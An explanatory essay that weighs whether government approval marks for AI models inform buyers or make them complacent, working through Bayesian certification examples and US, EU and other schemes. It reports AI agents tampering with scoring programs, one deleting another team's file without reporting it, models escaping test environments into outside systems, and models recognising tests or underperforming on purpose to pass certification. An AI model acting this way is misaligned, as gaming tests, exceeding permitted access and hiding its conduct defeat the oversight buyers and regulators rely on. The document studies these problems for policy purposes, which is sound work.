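# Would government approval marks for AI models inform buyers or make them complacent?

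## What a mark must do to inform a buyer

An approval mark is a public sign, issued or authorised by a government, that a product has passed a stated check. It may be a label, a seal, a grade or an entry in a register, such as the energy label on a refrigerator or the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Governments have begun to test, register and certify artificial intelligence (AI) models as well. The certifier is the body that examines the product and grants or refuses the mark. The threshold is the level of measured quality at which the certifier grants it. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, and either the maker or an outside body carries it out.

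Supporters expect approval marks to help buyers who cannot judge an AI model for themselves. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, made this case in *Market Development* (2024), arguing that grading or certifying AI systems could enlarge the market for trustworthy ones and citing Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, as a precedent. It also conceded that a new scheme would find it hard to gain legitimacy and credibility. Sceptics worry that buyers who see a mark will stop checking, and the same mark could have both effects.

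### What the buyer cannot see

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One test measures how often an agent (a model that works through a task on its own) cheats, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the averages ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

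A sales demonstration could look equally good for the models at either end of that range. The maker's name is a rough guide at best, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A certifier that set a threshold of 5% might pass or fail Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by chance, because its score of 4.1% has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the models also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material that an agent reads. Any mark therefore needs to state what the model is good at.

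*AI Certification* (2021), a paper on how certification might work for AI, borrows two terms for qualities that stay hidden after purchase. Credence attributes are qualities a buyer cannot confirm even by using the product. Potemkin attributes are harder to verify, because nobody outside the firm can confirm them without inside information. How a developer handled its training data would be an example of a Potemkin attribute.

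The standard account of how hidden quality affects a market is the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded him a share of that year's prize in economics, judged the article probably the most important single contribution to its field. Akerlof's example is second-hand cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The owner knows the car's quality and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. At that price owners of good cars prefer to keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

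Akerlof's model of the used-car market shows that trade can stop entirely when buyers can't judge quality. Quality in the model is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so he refuses to pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the better cars among those remaining leave the market too. At any price, the average car on sale is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold. Akerlof named guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing as institutions that counteract the problem, and he included diplomas and other certificates under licensing.

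AI models do sell, so the extreme case does not describe them, but a milder version might. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment that simulated a market of good and bad AI systems on Akerlof's pattern. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer who pays for safety teams and adversarial testing cannot recover the cost, because careless competitors use the same marketing language and buyers discount everyone's claims equally. Investors have a similar problem. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited in the paper, 73% agreed that companies with stronger practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

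Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that more disclosure would not fix this. A developer who documents a model's weaknesses exposes them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival who keeps quiet avoids that exposure. Nobody verifies voluntary disclosures, so readers have limited reason to trust them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues instead want an institution with no conflict of interest with the AI industry to certify systems. It would examine systems in actual use and count benefits as well as harms, and its results would have to be comparable across firms and usable in the market.

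They address the objection that the necessary measurements do not exist by arguing that frontier laboratories already hold much of the evidence, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that it needs to be standardised and verified. Another objection is that law is the more legitimate instrument. They answer that statutes come slowly and that certification can give buyers some information in the meantime. They grant that many buyers will still choose by price or convenience unless the certificate is built into procurement rules and the decisions of insurers and investors.

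The reply about measurement is the weakest of these. The same paper argues that current tests examine the model apart from its use, and that capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A certifier who verifies the results can confirm that the tests took place and were reported accurately, but this does not correct the tests' defects. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also do not address buyers who treat the certificate as a substitute for checks they used to make.

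### When a mark is evidence

Suppose 1,000 AI models are on offer and 700 of them are good, meaning their true quality reaches the threshold. Every developer applies for the mark. The certifier makes mistakes, giving the mark to only 90% of the good models and to 30% of the bad ones.

| | Good | Bad | Total | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 630 | 90 | 720 | 87.5% |
| Unmarked | 70 | 210 | 280 | 25% |
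| All models | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

In an illustrative example, a buyer who knows nothing about a model should put the chance that it is good at 70%. If it carries the mark, he should raise his estimate to 87.5%, and if it does not, he should lower it to 25%. The example simplifies by assuming that models are either good or bad, that the buyer knows how often the certifier errs, and that he picks at random among the models he finds acceptable. It also assumes that the mark does not change the number of good models, although supporters of certification hope it will increase that number.

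The general condition does not depend on these numbers. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived it for the privacy seals that websites display. He began with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(good | mark) = P(mark | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(mark | good) × P(good) + P(mark | bad) × P(bad)]

P(good | mark) is the probability that a model with the mark is good. In the example, the top line is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, the share of all models that are both good and marked. The bracket adds the share that are bad but marked, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 0.72. Dividing 0.63 by 0.72 gives 87.5%.

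For the mark to raise the buyer's estimate, P(good | mark) must be larger than P(good). Dividing both sides by P(good) and multiplying by the bracket turns this requirement into:

P(mark | good) > P(mark | good) × P(good) + P(mark | bad) × P(bad)

Now subtract P(mark | good) × P(good) from both sides. Since P(good) and P(bad) add up to 1, what remains is:

P(mark | good) × P(bad) > P(mark | bad) × P(bad)

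And P(bad) cancels:

P(mark | good) > P(mark | bad)

A mark is informative if good products get it more often than bad ones, so that seeing it should raise a buyer's estimate of quality. This condition doesn't depend on the share of good products in the market, but that share affects how much the buyer's estimate rises and how high it ends up. If 95% of models were good, the same certifier's mark would raise the estimate only from 95% to 98%. If 20% were good, the mark would more than double the estimate, to 43%, but most marked models would still be bad.

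Edelman also showed that an equivalent test is to compare marked products with unmarked ones. The mark is informative if the marked ones are good more often. This test is easier to apply because a researcher can count failures in both groups without knowing how the certifier reached its decisions.

It is hard to say how often a real certifier of AI would pass bad models, but testers acknowledge that their methods can fail. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that detecting cheating usually depends on human inspection or a second AI model acting as judge, and that both can be unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*) and the US government's standards agency, NIST, both warn that their own tools for detecting cheating may miss cases.

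### Who applies, and how the bar slips

Accurate examination is not enough to make a mark informative if the wrong developers apply. In adverse selection, the sellers with most to hide are the keenest to obtain the mark. Akerlof took the term from insurance, where the people who most want a policy tend to be those who expect to claim on it. In the example, suppose that only a quarter of the developers of good models apply, perhaps because their reputation suffices, while every developer of a bad model does. The certifier is as careful as before, but now only 22.5% of good models get the mark, against 30% of bad ones. A marked model is then good with probability 64%, compared with 72% for an unmarked one, so the buyer would do better to avoid the mark. Edelman found this reversal in practice, with sites under the best-known privacy seal more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites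 without it.

A certifier can also reduce a mark's value through grade inflation, which is a rise in the share of products that pass, or in the grades given, without a matching rise in quality. Suppose every developer applies again, and the certifier has become so lenient that 80% of bad models pass, up from 30%. A marked model is now good with probability 72%, and an unmarked one with probability 54%. The mark still meets Edelman's condition, since good models pass more often (90%) than bad ones (80%), but it raises the buyer's estimate only two points above the 70% he would have guessed without it. He can't easily notice the leniency, because the rise in marked models from 720 to 870 could also mean that developers had improved their products.

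One cause of leniency is seller-pays certification, in which the firm being examined chooses and pays the certifier. Edelman points out that such a certifier earns a fee only when it grants a seal.

Edelman considers two reasons why a worthless mark may survive, even though no seller would pay for it if buyers saw through it. Some buyers learn slowly and judge the mark by the products that carried it in earlier years, so worse sellers who get the mark later benefit from the reputation of honest early holders. Others never learn, and if there are enough of them, the mark stays profitable. Either way, the buyer's belief about the certifier's error rates, which the example takes as given, is likely to lag behind the truth.

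### When the buyer stops checking

So far we have assumed that the buyer has only the mark to rely on. But many buyers of AI, especially companies, can run their own tests. Complacency means that a buyer drops their own checks because the product carries a mark.

Suppose the buyer's tests catch 80% of bad models and reject no good ones. Without any mark, he is left with the 700 good models and 60 bad ones, so 7.9% of the models he adopts are bad. If he relies on the mark instead of testing, he chooses among 630 good models and 90 bad ones, and 12.5% are bad. If he considers only marked models and still tests them, he is left with 630 good models and 18 bad ones, and 2.8% are bad. The right-hand column below shows the results for the lenient certifier.

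| What the buyer relies on | Bad share of adopted models, if 30% of bad models get the mark | The same, if 80% of bad models get it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| Own tests only | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Mark only | 12.5% | 27.6% |
| Mark and own tests | 2.8% | 7.1% |

An informative mark can therefore raise the risk. It does so here because it separates good models from bad ones less well than the tests it displaces. Bad models get the mark a third as often as good ones, but pass the buyer's tests only a fifth as often. To replace those tests without loss, the certifier would have to pass no more than 18% of bad models. A buyer who can't test models gains from the mark in either column, though very little with the lenient certifier.

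Some complacency does no harm. A buyer who insists on the original mark could relax his own tests until they caught 40% of bad models, down from 80%, and still be no worse off than when he had tests and no mark.

It may also be reasonable for a buyer to stop testing once models carry the mark. Without the mark, testing lowers his risk by 22 percentage points, from 30% to 7.9%. With it, testing lowers his risk by about 10 points, from 12.5% to 2.8%. If a round of testing costs him as much as a 15-point reduction in risk is worth, he is right to test models without the mark and to stop when they have it. He saves money, but a larger share of the models he uses are bad. If he alone bears the harm from a bad model, that choice is his to make. It is different for a hospital or a bank, whose patients or customers bear part of the harm but have no say in whether it keeps testing.

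The 2.8% figure also depends on the assumption that a bad model that passes certification is no more likely than other bad models to pass the buyer's tests. This may be too optimistic, because a certifier and a buyer who use similar tests will tend to miss the same models. In the worst case, all 60 bad models that the buyer's tests miss would be among the 90 bad models that carry the mark. Then 8.7% of the models that carry the mark and pass the buyer's tests would be bad, slightly more than the 7.9% from tests alone. Buyers learn the most beyond what the mark tells them by testing for what the certifier did not, such as how the model behaves in their own setting.

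### When the product changes

A certifier examines one version of a product. If the product changes after testing but still shows the mark, the approval is stale. This matters for AI because developers can alter a model after release without the buyer doing anything.

A model with the original mark has an 87.5% chance of being good on the day of the test. That chance falls if later updates can make a good model worse, none of them repairs a bad model, and the certifier never retests. If each update has an independent 5% chance of pushing a good model below the threshold, a good model has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving ten updates. The marked model's chance of being good is then about 52%. After only five updates, it is already below 70%, the chance for a new model the buyer knows nothing about.

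Marked models still rank above unmarked ones with the same run of updates, which have declined too, from 25% to 15%. A buyer who must choose between two old models should therefore take the marked one. But he would be wrong to treat the mark as evidence of how good the model is today when deciding whether to adopt it at all. The updates change the table in the same way a lenient certifier would. After ten updates, 59% of the models that are now bad carry the mark, up from 30%, though nobody has lowered the standard. A buyer who ran his own tests only once, at the time of purchase, has the same problem with his results.

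Testing every update afresh would prevent this, but it would take more time and money as the pace of change increased. A compromise is the predetermined change plan, which is approved with the product and describes the later changes that need no new approval. Its value depends on how tightly it limits the developer. If each permitted change had a 0.5% chance of spoiling a good model instead of 5%, the marked model would still have an 83% chance of being good after ten changes.

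## The United States: voluntary federal tests and the outside auditors of 2026

The US government issues no approval mark for general-purpose AI models. It does test some of them before release if their developers agree, and in September 2026 it got six companies to promise to hire outside auditors. Neither arrangement's stated purpose is to inform buyers, but buyers may come to treat both as seals of approval.

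### What the government tests

Federal testing of frontier models began in 2024, when the Commerce Department office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined in May 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models*, 2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), which analyzes how federal purchasing could turn such tests into requirements. The first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

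President Donald Trump added another channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly their skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

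A developer can ask for that decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", outside organisations that get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order's text ties the 30 days to this earlier, limited release, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes them as running up to public release. The whole process is voluntary, and under an explicit clause nothing in these provisions authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a developer may release a model that the government has never seen.

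The administration announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, and it invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to discuss it the next day. It did not release the testing metrics, the reporting requirements or details of which results it would disclose, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others asked the president to release it in a coalition letter of 9 September.

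A buyer can therefore learn that the government measures cyber capability and that developers take part by choice, but not what the test consists of or where the threshold lies. CAISI's reports used to offer a little more, but Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that, a week after the signing, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order.

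Even a published designation would be easy to misread. The threshold in the order marks a level of danger, whereas a certifier's threshold normally marks a level of quality. Tillipman describes the designation as closer to a classified risk label than to a seal of approval. A model below the threshold could be well made or simply weaker.

### How a voluntary test becomes a mark

Tillipman argues that most agencies that buy AI lack the staff, test environments and classified threat information to judge a frontier model's cyber capability, and that no official wants to have chosen the model that later causes a major incident. Once a vendor can say that the government has evaluated its model, an official can cite that evaluation to defend choosing it.

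An agency might begin by giving participating vendors a better technical rating when it compares bids. Competitors then have a reason to take part, and the agency can later make participation a condition of bidding. FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, went through similar stages. It started as guidance to agencies and became in practice a requirement for selling them cloud services, and then Congress wrote it into law. Main contractors can also pass these requirements on to their suppliers, so a developer with no government contract may still face them.

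Private buyers could follow federal agencies. Tillipman's precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors documented their compliance for federal customers, and other large buyers started asking for the same documents. PYMNTS expects commercial pressure from banks, insurers and government contractors to give the AI test more weight than the word "voluntary" suggests, and says banks and other regulated companies could treat it as something close to a seal of inspection.

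The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These buyers are among the least able to test a model, and a small hospital that gets one through a federal programme could easily assume that the government has vouched for it.

That assumption could harm buyers. Suppose every developer takes part in the federal test and may say so whatever the result. Good and bad models would then carry the claim "completed federal review" equally often, so a buyer couldn't use it to tell them apart. In the earlier example, a buyer who dropped his own tests because of the claim would raise the share of bad models among those he adopts from 7.9% to 30%.

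A buyer could learn something from a developer's participation if careful developers volunteered more often than careless ones. That is possible, and the Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part. But the 30-day review is for models above the threshold, so the reviewed models will also tend to be the ones most useful to an attacker.

Companies have begun to mention their participation in public. OpenAI said within days of the signing that it would give the government early access to covered models. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News, 1 October 2026) reports that Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access. A hurried reader could mistake early access for a test result.

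De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government could attract developers by letting them say their models "successfully completed" the 30-day review. The word "successfully" would mean little unless the public knew how a model could fail. De Mooy proposes a fixed list of outcomes, from permission to proceed (with or without conditions) to restriction under a named legal authority, with written reasons for each.

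### The auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns the companies' safety controls more than individual models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

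- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

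The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this promise to a series of incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

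The accord had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The commitments were still voluntary when Stan wrote on 6 December, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

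Each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor has the same commercial incentives as in seller-pays certification. If each company also writes its own minimum standards, two companies' controls can both pass their audits even though one company set much lower standards than the other. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who leads the government's AI task force, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write them, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

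An auditor's approval would be evidence about the company's controls. A company's monitoring might work as designed while its model still cheated on one task in five, and a customer would care more about the cheating.

Customers may not see the auditor's conclusions either. Under the accord, these go to the board committee, and the December commitments include announcing each company's timetable but not publishing audit findings. How much this matters depends on what a company would otherwise keep to itself. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An independent committee might have taken such warnings more seriously, but customers would still not have heard them.

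If the six companies keep to the December date, having an auditor will not distinguish them from one another, but it could distinguish them from developers outside the accord, such as Microsoft, which agreed to CAISI's tests in May. For now the pressure to comply is mostly reputational. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, Trump called it "morally binding", and the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

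### The case for secrecy

The administration defends a voluntary process mainly by arguing that heavy regulation would stifle American innovation. According to JURIST, the White House says it works "hand-in-hand" with industry, in contrast to the top-down approach it attributes to the Biden administration. The Congressional Research Service notes that early access may also let agencies find vulnerabilities before the public can use a model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed the order as an important step. Under the order, any access developers grant comes with safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property.

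Tillipman suggests some self-interested reasons for the companies' enthusiasm. Companies that take part early can help write the terms, and a working voluntary scheme is a good argument against a mandatory one. They had also seen how, after a contract dispute, the government labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, although a court temporarily blocked both measures.

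The critics object to secrecy about the rules, but they do not want everything published. Tillipman accepts that a benchmark would be gamed almost immediately if its prompts, attack methods and scoring rules were public. De Mooy calls security review before release "reasonable in principle". She points to export controls on encryption, where for decades the government published the key lengths that triggered review and kept its assessment methods classified. She wants the same for AI, along with a maximum length for reviews, a right of appeal and yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed and with what outcome.

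For buyers, the statistics might be the most useful item on that list, because the share of models that pass limits how informative a pass can be. Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 models are good, and that 990 pass. Even if all the good models pass, a model that passed has at most a 71% chance of being good (700 ÷ 990), barely above the 70% a buyer would have assumed without the test. If only 750 pass, the maximum rises to 93%. A buyer could work this out from the pass rate and a rough estimate of how many models are good, without seeing the test questions.

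Secrecy makes it hard to check whether the certifier passed the right models, and a high ceiling does not show that it did. The NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo by Mingyan Liu, argues that this weakens the framework's credibility because no qualified outsider is in a position to catch mistakes.

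The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Officials can keep the questions secret and still publish the subjects, the pass rate and the possible outcomes. The administration's general case against burdensome regulation is not a reason to withhold that information.

### What the test leaves out

A model's score on a cyber benchmark is weak evidence of whether it will do a customer's work reliably. Gray Swan's rankings suggest that even one kind of safety can be a poor guide to another. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security.

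A narrow benchmark helps buyers only if they know how narrow it is. A defender of the order could reply, with some justification, that nobody offered the benchmark as a test of reliability and that a narrow test is easier to do well. Evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure remain notoriously difficult to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and assessors can't easily foresee how customers will use a system.

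Customers also rarely use a model by itself. De Mooy observes that risk increasingly comes from systems in which several models call one another, share memory and use tools. Testing each model separately would miss failures that arise from what the combined system can access. She does not expect the federal review to solve this problem, but thinks it should at least acknowledge the gap.

Then there is the problem, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues raised, of models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. The effect on a certificate is easy to work out in a simple case. Let *c* be the share of real tasks on which a model cheats, and *r* the share of test runs in which it realises that it is in a test and behaves well. In the remaining runs it cheats as usual. Then:

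measured cheating rate = *c* × (1 − *r*)

With a threshold of 5%, the model gets the certificate if *c* is below 5% ÷ (1 − *r*). The threshold works as intended when the model never recognises the test. If it recognises half the test runs, it can cheat on nearly 10% of real tasks and still pass. If it recognises 80% of the runs, it can cheat on nearly 25%. More test runs would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model cheats in tests, not on real tasks.

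The error favours bad models, since good ones would have passed anyway. It may also grow. If each generation of models is better at spotting tests, more will pass even if they are no more honest than the last, causing grade inflation without any leniency by the certifier.

In a capability test such as the NSA's, the corresponding worry is that a model might deliberately underperform. It would look less skilled at hacking than it is and could stay below the threshold for special handling.

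Keeping a benchmark secret stops developers from training a model on the questions, but the model might still notice that the setting is artificial. Examiners could do more by comparing test results with records of the model's behaviour in real use. The accord's auditors might be better placed than the government's testers to make this comparison, because the controls the auditors assess include monitoring during deployment. It is unclear whether the companies will show them the underlying records.

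### Proposals for a public certificate

Several proposals would bring the United States closer to an approval mark that buyers could use. Many depend on third-party assessment, in which someone other than the developer examines the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology expects this to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise if the rules are well designed.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026) have circulated a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. By De Mooy's account, it combines transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. It identifies those systems by whether the computation used in training reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers can measure that computation and know the amount before training begins. De Mooy argues that the threshold should serve only as a first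 screen, because a developer can stay just under it, more efficient methods get more capability from the same computation, and later fine-tuning can change what a model does at little cost. A certificate required only above the threshold would therefore miss some capable models.

State laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, have also made evaluation a central part of frontier AI governance, according to *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. Garcia and Siegel Singh object that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by developers or by assessors the developers select. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers would opt in and cover the cost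 through fees, but the clearinghouse would assign their auditors, so an auditor could no longer win business by being easy on a client.

Garcia and Siegel Singh would not simply give the job to a federal agency, because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have left agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan pressure. The main weakness of their plan is probably that joining is voluntary. Developers who expect a bad report can stay away, so the clearinghouse would examine mostly the better ones. The scheme could still help buyers if they treated a developer's absence as a warning, but they would have to know that the developer had been free to join.

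Liu's memo has a narrower aim. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors for the classified benchmark. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money, but adding them would make the process take longer. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The plan could make the designations more accurate, but it would not by itself make them public.

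Tillipman would put CAISI in charge of a public standard. CAISI would publish a common method, accredited assessors would run the tests, and the NSA would supply classified details in a confidential annex.

| Arrangement | Who examines | Who picks the examiner | What a buyer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Government, with the NSA director deciding | Government | No results promised |
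| September accord | External auditor | The company | That the company has an auditor |
| Clearinghouse | Accredited auditor | The clearinghouse | That the auditor is accredited |
| Tillipman's design | Accredited assessor | Left open | The standard and the test method |

Proposals also differ on whether a bad result would keep a model off the market. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* supports independent oversight and argues that businesses and the public need reliable information about how developers evaluate their models. But the evaluator it proposes could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

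If models that fail the test stay on sale, a buyer needs to see each result, but he can compare models that passed with models that did not. If the government removes the failures, being on sale serves as the mark, so even a buyer who has never heard of the test gets some protection. But he has no unmarked models to compare with, and it becomes harder for anyone to notice if the examiners have grown lenient.

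## Marks already given to AI in the European Union, China and Dubai

The European Union, China and Dubai each have an approval mark that covers AI, although the European one isn't compulsory yet. The marks differ in what gets checked, who checks it, what the buyer sees and what happens when the product changes.

| Mark | Object of the check | Examiner | Visible sign | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
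| EU, most listed uses | Quality system and technical documents | The maker | CE mark | New assessment if the change is substantial |
| EU, some biometric systems and regulated products | The same, with outside tests possible | A "notified body" | CE mark with the body's number | The same |
| China | Training data, answers to risky questions, refusals | The provider, then the regulator | Model name and registration number | New assessment if the update is important |
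| Dubai | The company's AI activity and economic impact | A government centre, using the applicant's information | Seal and serial number | No link to a product version |

### The CE mark

Makers put the letters CE on toys, lifts and medical devices to declare that these products meet EU law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the mark to "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Others are safety components in products that EU law already regulates (Annex I), such as medical devices. Most AI falls outside both groups. The European Commission cites an estimate, made while it was preparing the law, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

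The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. A maker that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

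For most Annex III uses, the maker assesses its own system, and no outsider has to check the assessment before the sale. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the legal text, sets out the steps. The maker first checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, satisfies the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, which include data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also checks that it developed the system as the documentation describes.

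The Act's preamble justifies this approach by saying that professional certifiers come from product safety and have little experience of the different risks that AI poses. The maker also has some advantages as an examiner, because it already has the inside information needed to check Potemkin attributes and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. But a careless maker may believe that its system complies, and fines deter only if regulators look for violations. In the earlier example, 70% of systems are good. If every maker of a good system and 80% of the makers of bad ones declared conformity, the mark would raise a buyer's estimate of the chance that a system is good from 70% to just 74%.

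A notified body is an outside certifier, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to examine products. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need one. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by biometric traits or infer their emotions. Their makers may still assess the systems themselves if they follow harmonised standards or official specifications that cover the requirements, but those standards do not exist yet. A maker that needs a notified body can choose any of them, according to the text on SpringLex, a website that reproduces EU laws. This is close to seller-pays certification. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, a public regulator examines it instead.

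Regulated products go through the assessment procedure in the law that already covers them. A medical device that already needed a notified body still needs one, and the assessment must now cover the AI requirements. Some manufacturers can assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, and they keep that option provided they also follow standards or official specifications for all the AI requirements. Under the 2026 amendments, putting AI in a product does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

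### What a buyer can read from it

Software carries a digital CE mark that buyers can reach through the interface or a machine-readable code. Under the European Commission's *Article 48*, the mark also includes the identification number of any notified body that took part in the assessment. A buyer of recruitment software who knows this rule can infer from a missing number that the maker assessed its own product. Most buyers probably don't know the rule, and the marks otherwise look the same.

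SpringLex's *Article 48 CE marking* defines the mark only as one by which "a provider indicates" that its system conforms. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129* gives the mark's purpose as letting systems move freely within the EU's internal market. Nobody designed the mark to help a buyer choose between two lawful products, since both must have it.

A missing mark will not be a dependable warning either. A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new rules apply can keep selling the same model without further certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. In 2028 a buyer could therefore find an old recruitment tool without a mark and a new one with it, both sold legally. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

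A maker can also take its system out of the scheme by concluding that it poses no significant risk, even though its use is on the list. The maker must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration entry. A buyer who finds no mark on such a system would have to consult the database to learn why, and the explanation there would be the maker's own judgement.

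### Why general-purpose models have no CE mark

The Act gives the mark to AI systems, and a model alone does not count as one. The Commission explains that a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. An ordinary chatbot has the interface but no high-risk purpose, so it gets no mark. A recruitment tool built on the same model would need one, but a buyer could learn nothing from that mark about a tutoring product that another company had built on the model.

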